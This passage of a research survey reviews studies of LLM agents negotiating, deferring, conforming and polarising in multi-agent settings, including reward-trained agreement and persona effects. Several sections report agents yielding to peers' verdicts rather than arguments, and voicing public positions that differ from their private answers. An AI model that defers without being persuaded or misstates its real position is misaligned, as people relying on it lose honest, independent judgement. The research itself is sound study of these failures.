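### Easy agreement and no agreement

More recent models do agree readily in trade. In the buyer-and-seller tasks of *From Chats to Markets*, negotiations lasted between 3.2 and 6.6 rounds on average, depending on the model, and only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent ran out of time. But the deals were poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score at 42.3, followed by GPT-5.4 at 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 34.8, all far below the maximum. The agents tended to settle for something like the 65–65 deal in the building dispute without looking for the 80–80 one.

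In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) found almost the opposite. Five agents, including an authority and the groups affected by its decision, negotiated a regulation that either limited trading by banks or set out a plan for emergency power cuts. Each agent had ranked objectives and red lines, but no points. On its turn, an agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and gave a short reason. After 15 turns, the authority would decide anything still unresolved. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

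Under the standard set-up, 179 of 180 negotiations ended without agreement. Three of the models have a reasoning mode, which lets them think privately before they answer. All 135 negotiations with this mode switched on also failed. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked much more flexible. Its agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs in the power-cut scenario, but they never closed a deal, so counting concessions would have misleadingly suggested that a compromise was under way.

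A private notebook did help. When each agent kept short notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions and the open issues, 141 of 180 negotiations reached agreement. None did when agents were instead given a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained, or when their notebooks had more general headings. Andric suggests that the notes help an agent see that a deal is close, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

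Andric used scripted negotiators with no language model to test whether holding out was simply rational, given that the authority would step in without penalizing the agents. Scripts that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. Agreement was therefore possible, although it doesn't follow that an agent with firm red lines should have sought it. Andric also cites research finding that roughly a third of real negotiated rulemaking proceedings reach full consensus. The agents without notes agreed far less often than that, and the agents with notes far more often.

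Andric's classifier counts a negotiation as a compromise if at least two parties keep conceding through the closing turns. Those parties have each given something up, which a compromise requires of every side. But because the negotiations aren't scored in points, nobody can check whether each side got its minimum.

The rules of the talks probably explain much of the contrast with the six-party game. In that game, the software automatically accepts a deal for an agent whenever it meets the agent's minimum. In Andric's negotiations, several agents had to commit publicly, and an agent could easily justify another counterproposal on any one turn. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also reports better results from structured protocols than from open-ended chat. An agreement rate therefore reflects both the model and the protocol, and is weak evidence of how accommodating the model is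 in general.

### Pairs that converge without reciprocity

Even when agents move towards each other, they may not be responding to each other. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* by giving agents a task that 764 people had already done. The player chooses one of nine locations on a line that leads towards a predator. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. The player loses 10 points if attacked. Attacks are more likely closer to the predator, but the player has to learn the odds from experience.

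Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the joint rounds, each agent predicted its partner's choice and then made its own in private, without exchanging messages. The pair's joint choice was the midpoint of the two, and they shared the result. Each agent then said how much of the credit or blame it deserved. All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with personas that made them risk-averse, risk-neutral or bold.

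The researchers chose the personas by testing how agents behaved with them, a check that many experiments lack. The two most cautious personas were useless for the experiment because agents given them never left location 1. The text that became the "averse" persona reads as neutral, since it tells the agent to choose the highest average payoff and to weigh gains and losses evenly.

Moving towards a partner in this task is a real concession. An agent that prefers location 3 and expects its partner to choose 7 will end up at 5 if it sticks to its preference. To pull the midpoint back towards 3, it should choose a location lower than 3, away from its partner. Yet on average both agents and people moved closer to their partners:

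| Measure | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement of the more cautious partner, in locations | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Movement of the bolder partner, in locations | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Correction on the next round, per location of distance | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Response to the partner's last move, per location moved | 0.15 | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Weight on the partner's preference, from −1 to 1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

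Agents and people moved similar distances on average, about 0.5 and 0.4 locations, but the agents started further apart and so closed a somewhat smaller part of the gap. They differed more in how they moved. A person four locations ahead of a partner typically dropped back about 1.5 locations on the next round, while an agent dropped back only 0.3. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move. If the cautious partner stepped forward, the bolder one tended to step back. The agents showed no detectable response of this kind.

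The agents may have converged partly to earn more points. The cautious agents moved most, and moving forward brought them larger rewards. Agents also gained 2.44 points per round from being in a pair, while people gained 1.44. Okada and colleagues fitted a model of each player's choices and found that 42 per cent of agents gave their partner's preference no weight or a negative weight, compared with 22 per cent of people.

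The agents' ratings of responsibility were a poor guide to their conduct. People who put more weight on their partner tended to be less self-serving, claiming less credit for successes relative to the blame they accepted for failures. The correlation was modest (−0.25) and weaker among agents (−0.15). After the researchers controlled for the distance between partners, it almost disappeared in agents (−0.04) but not in people (−0.13). However, the agents chose "equally both of us" in 74 per cent of their ratings, and so little variation limits how strongly the ratings could correlate with behaviour. It is safer to conclude that such ratings carry little information about how an agent behaves than that its judgements and choices have separate causes.

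If only one partner moves, the pair hasn't compromised, because the other partner has given nothing up. The one that moved may have capitulated, or may have learned from the results that its old choice was a bad one. On average, both partners in these pairs gave some ground, so the typical pair meets the first half of the definition. The second half doesn't apply, since the players had no minimum score and no way to leave.

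The definition of compromise does not require reciprocity, since two parties can reach the 80–80 deal through a single good offer. Reciprocity alone may not produce agreement, because Andric's scripted negotiators that conceded only after someone else had never closed a deal. But it does protect the side that concedes. An agent that keeps conceding whatever its partner does will do badly against one that holds its position, and a final result halfway between two agents won't reveal this weakness. The evidence here comes from one model in a task without conversation, so agents that can explain their offers may behave differently.

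### Training models to agree

Developers could also train models to compromise, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. They used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that minimises spending and one that pays for the best resources. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Two copies of the model receive a dilemma and opposed personas. One copy is learning, and the other stays fixed for that round of training.
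2. They talk for up to seven turns. After each turn, GPT-4o mini judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, the learning copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they run out of turns, the score is 0.
4. The researchers do this eight times for each dilemma and adjust the model to make the better-scoring dialogues more likely.

The score measures what Anantaprayoon and colleagues call Collective Agency, a broad ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The size of each adjustment depends on how a dialogue's score $r_i$ compares with those of the other dialogues in its group:

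$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose seven dialogues score 4 and the eighth ends without agreement and scores 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so each successful dialogue gets a normalized score of +0.38 and the failed one gets −2.65. Training therefore pushes the model away from the failure seven times as hard as it pushes the model towards each success.

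During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. In paired comparisons of the written solutions, GPT-5.2 picked the trained model's handling of the conflict over the original's in 63 per cent of cases when the models sampled their answers at random, and in 57 per cent when they always chose the most likely words, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. A version trained on the same ideal without negotiation did worse than the original, winning about 40 per cent of comparisons. Negotiation practice therefore seems to add something that training on the ideal alone does not. The researchers didn't test which part of the practice was responsible, and the dilemmas themselves may have helped.

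The training objective favours agreement, because a failed negotiation always scores 0 and an agreed plan typically scores 4 or more. Any successful training would therefore raise the agreement rate. Both agents were also instructed to consider each other's aims and look for solutions that advance Collective Agency, so they had a shared goal as well as opposed ones. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

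The scoring instructions reward "synthesis", in which everyone gains. They don't particularly favour compromise, which they treat as a result in which everyone loses a little. The 80–80 deal would count as a synthesis, but many conflicts offer nothing like it. A model that learns to look for synthesis everywhere may learn to describe a one-sided deal as if both sides had won.

In one published dialogue, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent must protect confidentiality and the other must seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes encouraging the client to confess voluntarily and states that this ensures the prisoner's release. But the client may refuse, and the proposal doesn't cover that case, the only one in which the two values really conflict. It preserves confidentiality almost entirely while offering only a hope of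 justice. GPT-5.2 nevertheless praised the answer as a realistic synthesis.

The measures can't show whether the trained model makes better compromises, because the personas had no minimum scores. If one agent abandoned its persona in the first message and accepted the other's plan, the dialogue would count as a quick success. The reward was also noisy. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 solutions with the same instructions, its scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4o mini's (r = 0.24), although the two scorers' averages rose together.

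A better test would give each agent a secret minimum score and include some disputes that have no acceptable deal. If the builder and the residents each needed 85 points, for example, no agreement could satisfy both, and a model that had learned to compromise would report that no deal was possible and end the negotiation. *Learning to Negotiate* gives that response a reward of zero.

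## When agents defer instead of being persuaded

Deference is easy to mistake for compromise or persuasion. Suppose the clinic's privacy agent wants to delete visit histories after a month, and the openness agent wants to keep them permanently. If they agree on a year, and a year meets both agents' minimums, they have compromised. If the openness agent explains that doctors use old records to spot dangerous drug combinations, and that fact changes the privacy agent's mind, the privacy agent has been persuaded. But if the privacy agent drops its proposal only because the other agent disagrees, it has deferred.

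Persuasion and deference can produce almost identical transcripts, because an agent that defers usually still writes a paragraph supporting its new position. Better arguments should win when agents persuade one another, whereas the outcome of deference depends on things like who speaks first and which agent is more stubborn. A high rate of agreement, such as the 98 per cent approval rate in the all-Claude version of the simulated town, could come from either persuasion or deference.

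### Taking away the reasons

The simplest test is to show an agent only the other agent's verdict. If it changes its view about as often as when it also reads the reasons, the reasons had little effect. The test also needs a control group, because a model may answer differently when asked again. Suppose researchers ask 100 copies of the privacy agent to reconsider, and 5 change their position. Another 100 copies learn only that the openness agent wants to keep the records, and 30 change. A further 100 also read the openness agent's reasons, and 40 change. Seeing the verdict and reasons together then accounts for 35 more changes than in the control group, and the verdict alone accounts for 25 of those.

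Researchers have begun to test whether agents that change their answers are deferring or have been persuaded. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares how GPT-4o responds to a peer's bare stance, a bare assertion, generic text that doesn't help with the question, and plausible but wrong reasoning. If the generic text moves the agent as much as a real argument does, the agent is reacting to being given an argument rather than to its content. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates each message's stated answer from its reasoning, and has the agent answer immediately after reading, before it can write any reasoning of its own.

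In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) instead removed the labels that let an agent tell its own earlier answer from a peer's. If agents follow the peer more when the labels are present, the increase must come from knowing which answer is the peer's. They found that agents followed a peer for this reason far more often than they clung to their own answers.

Deference can be sensible on a factual question, since a peer's answer is some evidence about the truth. But with assigned values, the openness agent's preference for open records is no evidence that the privacy agent should care less about privacy. If the privacy agent changes its position after seeing only the other agent's verdict, it fails to represent its assigned value. The cultural agents of Xu and colleagues may have deferred in this way when they saw one another's answers and became more alike.

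Agents that resist may not be acting on conviction either. Ni and Zou found that one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to the majority on factual questions 8 per cent of the time when its earlier answer was visible and 89 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden. Much of its resistance apparently depended on having the answer visible. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a related design for moral dilemmas, such as who should get a scarce hospital bed. Some prompts tell the model what it supposedly answered before, and other trials place it among peers, one of which has a fixed, scripted position.

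### Three models judge everyday quarrels

*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) is the most detailed study of deference over values. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign blame in quarrels from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. From 3,272 posts from early 2025, they kept the 1,000 on which human commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They had no assigned personas or values, so any disagreement came from their trained dispositions or from chance.

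In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict and up to two paragraphs of explanation without seeing the other's answer. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The prompt told them that the correct verdict mattered most and that they shouldn't switch to a wrong one just to agree.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
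| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

(The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives their overall agreement rate as 87.1 per cent, which would leave 12.9 per cent unresolved.)

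The rates in the last column are shares of all 1,000 quarrels, but a model had reason to change its verdict only when the pair disagreed. GPT and Gemini disagreed at first in 464 cases. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of these (89 per cent) and GPT in six. The pair reached agreement in only 290, so in more than 120 cases Gemini changed its verdict without ending in agreement with GPT. It may have chosen a verdict in between, such as blaming both sides, or switched and then returned to its original verdict.

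GPT almost never accepted Claude's arguments in these debates except when the models answered in turn. In that format, the second model read the first model's verdict and explanation before giving its own. When Claude went first and GPT second, nearly 90 per cent of cases ended in agreement in the first round. Gemini also agreed with whichever model went before it in roughly 90 per cent of cases. Claude's arguments were presumably no better when it spoke first, so their quality can't explain why GPT accepted them so much more often.

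When GPT went first and Claude second, about 40 per cent of cases ended in the first round, well below the 66 per cent on which the two agreed without contact. Claude may have looked for something to dispute because it went second, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The format therefore affected who got blamed. GPT sided with the poster in 79 to 85 per cent of its first verdicts, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for the other two models. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT did not change its verdicts, which made the final verdicts more lenient. When all three models answered in turn, GPT steered over 70 per cent of cases in the poster's favour if it went first and Claude went last. The effect disappeared when Claude went second.

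### Inertia and conformity in numbers

To separate these influences, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates together. It gives each possible verdict $v$ a score, and a higher score makes that verdict more likely:

$$\text{score}(v)=\theta_{v}+\phi_{v}+\alpha\,[v=\text{own last verdict}]+\gamma_{\text{prev}}\,n_{\text{prev}}+\gamma_{\text{within}}\,n_{\text{within}}$$

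Here $\theta_v$ is the language model's general tendency to give the verdict, and $\phi_v$ is how well the verdict suits the quarrel. Inertia, $\alpha$, is a bonus for the verdict the language model gave in the previous round. The two $\gamma$ terms represent conformity, adding a bonus for each time the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds ($n_{\text{prev}}$) or earlier in the current round ($n_{\text{within}}$). In the simultaneous format, $n_{\text{within}}$ is always zero.

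These bonuses are in log-odds, so adding 2 multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by $e^2$, or about 7.4. An inertia of 2 would therefore raise a verdict's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, or from 10 to 45 per cent.

The table gives each estimate and, in brackets, the probability it would produce from even odds:

| Influence | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
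| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inertia | 2.11 (89%) | 1.50 (82%) | 1.04 (74%) |
| Conformity to earlier rounds | 0.26 (56%) | 0.38 (60%) | 0.01 (50%) |
| Conformity within the round | 2.16 (90%) | 0.05 (51%) | 1.65 (84%) |

GPT has both the most inertia and the most conformity within a round. The two are compatible because inertia applies only once a model has given a verdict. On its first turn, GPT has no earlier verdict to repeat, and it follows whoever has already spoken. After that, its own last verdict influences it about as much as one peer's verdict in the same round. The pattern resembles what Ni and Zou found when they hid an agent's earlier answer.

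The near-zero estimate for Gemini's conformity to earlier rounds is hard to reconcile with its simultaneous debates against GPT, where it switched to GPT's verdict in more than 280 cases. The term for each case may have absorbed some of GPT's influence, since the effect of GPT repeating a verdict in every round also looks like an effect of the case itself.

"Conformity" here refers to a pattern in the verdicts. The models always saw each other's explanations as well, so the estimates mix deference with persuasion, and separating the two would require running the experiment without explanations. The researchers also ran each debate only once. They noted in 2025 that newer models had already overtaken all three, and several generations have followed since. The estimates apply to those three models, though the method would work on any model.

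### Shared reasons and requests for consensus

If agents persuade one another, their reasons should converge along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either. If two explanations have five values each and share three, their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

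Similarity was about 0.4 to 0.5 when models agreed on a verdict, and lower when they disagreed. It rose by 30 to 60 per cent in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6 to 17 per cent in debates that never reached consensus. Models that changed their verdicts also adopted values from their opponents. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal liberty, while GPT most often adopted empathy and understanding.

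An agent that adopts another agent's verdict and cites that agent's values may have been persuaded, but it may also have deferred. Once it switches, it has to justify the new verdict, and the obvious way is to use the values in the explanation it has just read. *Who Convinced Whom?* is useful here because it has the agent answer before writing anything, so the agent's later justification can't have produced that answer.

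The researchers then reran the simultaneous debates with a prompt that made consensus as important as correctness and allowed the models to change verdicts for the sake of agreement if that seemed reasonable. GPT revised its verdicts in roughly 15 per cent of cases against Claude, a fivefold increase, and roughly 11 per cent against Gemini, an eighteenfold increase. Claude and Gemini also became more flexible, but the change was smaller.

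Agreement rose from 90.6 to 93.8 per cent for Claude and GPT, and from 87.1 to 88.5 per cent for Claude and Gemini. The researchers describe these gains as small given how much more often the models changed their verdicts. Some pairs swapped verdicts, because neither model knew when it answered that the other was also about to change. Strength of argument can hardly explain a swap, since each model would have to be persuaded by an argument that the other was abandoning.

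An earlier workshop version, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, goes further and concludes that prompts for flexibility often reduced agreement between the models. That doesn't fit GPT and Gemini, whose agreement rate rose from 82.6 to 92.7 per cent with these prompts, more than halving the number of cases they left unresolved.

### National personas under group pressure

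*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) describes an older experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now mainly of historical interest. Each agent was given a nationality to represent and privately answered a question from an international opinion survey, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. The researchers dropped agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. Groups of five then discussed the question, either as a debate or as a collaboration, and each agent answered again in private.

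In the debates, the chance that an agent changed its private answer depended on how the group had split beforehand:

| Initial split | Agent's place in the group | Changed private answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | Part of a unanimous group | 14.5% |
| 4–1 | One of the majority | 31.3% |
| 4–1 | Lone dissenter | 46.0% |
| 3–2 | One of the minority | 43.5% |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | Everyone disagrees | 74.4% |

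The unanimous groups show roughly how often an agent changes its answer without opposition. Lone dissenters changed about three times as often, and 88 per cent of those that changed ended up with the group's answer. Instructions to argue made only a modest difference, as 51 per cent of lone dissenters changed in the collaborations.

Some agents changed their position only in public. The researchers report that lone dissenters whose private view was the same beforehand and afterward had voiced a different view in the discussion about half the time. Without the private interviews, an observer would have counted these agents as persuaded.

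The pressure affected agents differently from people. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, a single ally made people much more willing to resist a majority. In the 3–2 groups here, an ally hardly helped agents resist, and agents changed most when there was no majority to follow. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that any opinion in the conversation influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears, because the other agents' views are part of its input. But a group can give five different answers only if the question has at least five options, and answers to such questions may be less stable even without discussion, so the 74.4 per cent figure probably overstates the discussion's effect.

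The agent that opened a discussion sometimes changed its position before anyone else had spoken, when it had learned only who else was taking part. The researchers interpret this as conformity to perceived pressure. If they are right, the agent was deferring to views it only expected the others to hold. But openers tended to move towards the answer that had been most common in private, which may also be the answer GPT-3.5 is most likely to give when its persona has little influence, so they may not have been deferring.

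A few agents lost their identity. In one debate, the Spanish agent began speaking as the French one. Such slips occurred about once in every 200 messages in collaborations. They were much less common in debates, where the paper gives the rate as 0.018 per cent in one place and one in 2,000 (0.05 per cent) in another. Between 1 and 2 per cent of final private answers matched neither the agent's original view nor anything anyone had said.

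### Personas that make agents more or less agreeable

A persona can encourage an agent to give way. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick or Qwen3-235B. They judged 131 relationship disputes, also from the "Am I the Asshole" forum, on a scale from 1 (the post's author is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Pairs that disagreed then argued for up to five rounds.

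Ideology and personality mattered most. Libertarian personas reached consensus more often than authoritarian ones, which also took longer to agree. Personas high in openness or agreeableness reached consensus more often too. Liu and colleagues also calculated how often the consensus matched each agent's first answer. It tended to match the first answers of personas low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion.

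Liu and colleagues discuss these results as differences in persuasiveness, but an agent whose prompt describes it as highly agreeable may give way because it is acting out that description, whatever the other side argues. Someone who adds a personality to make a simulated negotiator more lifelike could unintentionally change how readily it defers.

An agent's confidence also doesn't show that an argument convinced it. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen rating, and found that it rose over the debate whether or not the agent had changed its answer.

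Unlike Sachdeva and van Nuenen, Liu and colleagues found that speaking order had no significant effect on confidence or consensus. This may be because both agents in Liu's persona debates recorded a judgement before either argued, so the second speaker already had a position to defend, whereas the second model in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sequential debates about blame did not. If so, asking every agent for a verdict before the discussion starts would remove much of the first speaker's advantage.

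### Debates designed to improve answers

Some developers of debate systems want agents to change their minds. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) paired small open models to judge whether the behaviour in a story fitted the etiquette of a particular country. The agents had no cultural personas, and the 2,600 stories from 75 countries had known answers. Each agent made a decision, commented on the other agent's and then decided again. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, settled any remaining disagreement.

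When the correct answers are known, researchers can check whether an agent was right to change its answer. Both agents were correct in 29.5 per cent of cases before the debate and in 63.7 per cent after it, and they rarely both changed from right to wrong. These results are reassuring, but the starting figure is suspiciously low. Working alone, the models were right about two-thirds of the time, and two models that accurate must both be right on at least a third of the questions. Their opening decisions in the debates must therefore have been less accurate than the decisions they made alone.

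The improvement over working alone was smaller. The average accuracy of individual agents rose from about 67 to about 72 per cent, and the larger model's rulings brought the final figure to 76.3 per cent, below the 79.2 per cent that the larger model scored on its own.

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, assigned agents Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian personas. The questions concern everyday customs, and most have no single right answer. Each agent answers from its own culture, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and another model combines the results. In the second round, the agents are instructed to align with one another's examples, find common ground and "maximize overall agreement".

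The agents in this system therefore agree partly because they were instructed to, so their agreement is little evidence of whether they would otherwise have deferred, persuaded one another or held firm. The instruction also seems to account for much of the system's success. In a test of its components, judges rated 80 per cent of the full system's answers as free of cultural bias, but only 61 per cent without the instruction. The test may have used the model Qwen3-8B, since the system's main result with that model was also 80 per cent. Qwen3-8B scored 63 per cent when it answered alone, so if it was the model tested, debate without the instruction did no better than a single model.

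The system's answers also show what can happen when agents are told to agree. Asked what people usually eat for breakfast, GPT-4o alone suggested eggs, toast or cereal. After the debate, the answer was "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink. Each culture lost its particular foods, though none gave way to another. That suits a system meant to avoid favouring any one culture, but in a dispute over values, an answer this general would hide the disagreement without settling it. A third round of debate lowered the score to 64 per cent, and Tan and colleagues suspect that too much revision removes useful cultural detail.

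The scores also depend heavily on the judge. One judge model rated 99 per cent of the GPT-4o version's answers as free of bias, and another rated 11 per cent of the same answers that way.

### When deference loses facts

Anthropic ran a test in which agents clearly should have held firm, which is often hard to judge in disputes over values. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had information of its own that pointed to the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. To choose correctly, agents have to mention what only they know, and the others have to give it more weight than the apparent consensus.

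Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups on the other Claude models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. If each of the four agents in a group voted by coin toss, the better option would get a majority, meaning at least three votes, 31 per cent of the time. Most of these groups did little or no better than chance.

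The result doesn't show how much of the failure was deference. An agent may have deferred, mentioning its private fact but voting with the others after they disagreed. Or it may never have mentioned the fact, perhaps because it didn't recognise it as important, which isn't deference. To separate the two cases, one could count how many private facts appeared in each discussion and check how the agents that held them then voted.

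Making agents more stubborn could create a different problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar because the liar's reports contradicted those of other scouts, so the right policy was to side with the majority over a lone dissenter. In the hidden-profile test, the same policy leads agents to disregard the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, and it chose the correct route about 85 per cent of the time even when the bad scout lied often. This suggests that a model can learn when to trust a lone dissenter.

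## Whether groups with mixed values polarise

Deference draws agents' positions together, but in a group with mixed values, each side could also leave a discussion more extreme than it entered. A group has polarised only if its members' positions have moved apart and ended up in opposed camps. Many results that researchers call polarisation lack one or the other.

Suppose six agents at the clinic rate how open patient records should be, from 1 (delete them after a month) to 5 (keep everything and show it to patients, doctors and auditors). Variance measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean, $\bar{x}$:

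$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 have a mean of 3. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4, so the variance is 4/6, or 0.67. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 have the same mean, but every rating is two points away from it, so the variance is 4, the highest possible on a 1-to-5 scale. If six agents all choose 5, the variance is 0, although all six ratings are extreme.

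| Before discussion | After discussion | Variance | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 0.67 → 4 | Polarisation |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4 → 4 | Lasting disagreement |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.67 → 0 | The whole group moved to one extreme |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | The same, but agents now talk only to those who share their rating | 0.67 → 0.67 | Clustering |

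Clustering concerns who talks to whom, so it needs its own measure. A common one is the E-I index, which compares the links between groups with the links within them:

$$\text{E-I}=\frac{\text{links between groups}-\text{links within groups}}{\text{all links}}$$

If nine of ten links stay within a group, the index is −0.8. An index of −1 means the groups have no contact.

### Groups that drift towards agreement

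Early experiments mostly found agreement. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and starting opinions on questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post and another read it and gave its own view, which a classifier scored from −2 to 2.

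Two agents started at each of the five points, so the standard deviation of their opinions was initially 1.49. By the end it had fallen to between 0.60 and 0.85, depending on how the researchers worded the claim and organised the agents' memory. The opinions moved towards the truth, and they did much the same when agents answered repeatedly without any contact with each other. GPT-3.5's training therefore explains a good part of the drift.

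Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to believe only information that supported their existing beliefs. The final standard deviation of opinions rose to between 1.24 and 1.65. The instruction mostly preserved disagreement that the agents already had, although the result is often cited as fragmentation. Two of the four versions ended below the starting value, a third ended almost exactly on it, and opinions clearly spread only in the fourth. Even there, the standard deviation was well below the 2.1 that two equal camps at opposite ends would produce.

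*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) also points to training as a source of agreement, citing evidence that models trained to behave as their developers want tend to seek consensus even without personas.

Training can also move a group to a position that none of its members started with. If agents only average their views with those of others, six agents rated between 2 and 4 can never reach 5. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups running on some model families did leave their starting range, measured by how much weight they gave to the correct answer. The paper explains this with an "anchor", a position the model moves towards whatever its initial opinion. Disputes over values have no correct answer, but a trained disposition could act as an anchor there too, and a whole group could then become extreme without any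 agent arguing for an extreme position.

### Echo chambers and partisan personas

Later studies of larger networks do report division. *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In one, by Piao and colleagues (2025), thousands of agents formed their own network and polarised. In the other, *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025), a recommendation algorithm chose whom each agent heard. However, "polarisation" means different things in different papers. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), it means that agents in a closed group became biased towards extreme stances. Two such groups would form a divided population only if they moved in opposite directions.

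Jiang and colleagues measured spread and clustering separately. They took starting stances on gun control and abortion from Reddit comments and gave them to 50 agents running on Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model. After every round, they linked each agent to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its original stance. For comparison, they ran the same networks with numerical agents, which have no language model and take a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions and their own original one.

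Clusters of like-minded agents formed in both populations, whatever network they started from, because the linking rule produces them. But the final variance in stances, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.304 among the language-model agents and 0.597 among the numerical ones. The language-model agents disagreed less partly because they failed to hold their original stances, moving further from them than the numerical agents did.

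In both populations, the first exchange pushed opinions into the middle and cut the variance to about 0.25. The variance then rose as agents found like-minded neighbours. Someone who began measuring after the first exchange might therefore report polarisation, although the agents were only moving back towards where they had started, and the language-model agents went only part of the way.

The wording of personas can divide agents before they meet. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from respondents to a US election survey and put 500 of them on a simulated Twitter, where they could repost messages and follow one another. A full persona included the respondent's party, their 2020 vote, and lists of people and groups they loved or hated. With full personas, almost no one followed a member of the other party, even though the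 feed favoured posts from the other side.

The researchers then removed these statements in stages. Removing the lists and the party label made the largest difference. When they also removed the vote, the share of links that crossed party lines came close to the 21.5 per cent observed among American legislators on Twitter, which corresponds to an E-I index of −0.57. At that point the agents still had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of the problems they considered most important. Removing the same statements only from the public profiles that other agents saw had little effect, so the division came mainly from each agent's own instructions.

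Legislators are an odd benchmark for ordinary users, and no version of the personas matched all the human data. The agents' answers from before the simulation are more telling. When questioned individually about the two parties, agents with full personas reported a gap in warmth 15 points wider than survey respondents did. Every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. The agents were therefore in opposed camps before they interacted, and they then declined to follow members of the other camp.

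Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records a person's views even on questions the person never thinks about, and a persona turns each answer into an instruction that is always active. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to every persona didn't dilute the political division. The cultural simulation of Atif and colleagues calls for similar caution, because it lost many of its moderate personas, mostly before the conversations could have changed them.

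### A few extremists among a hundred agents

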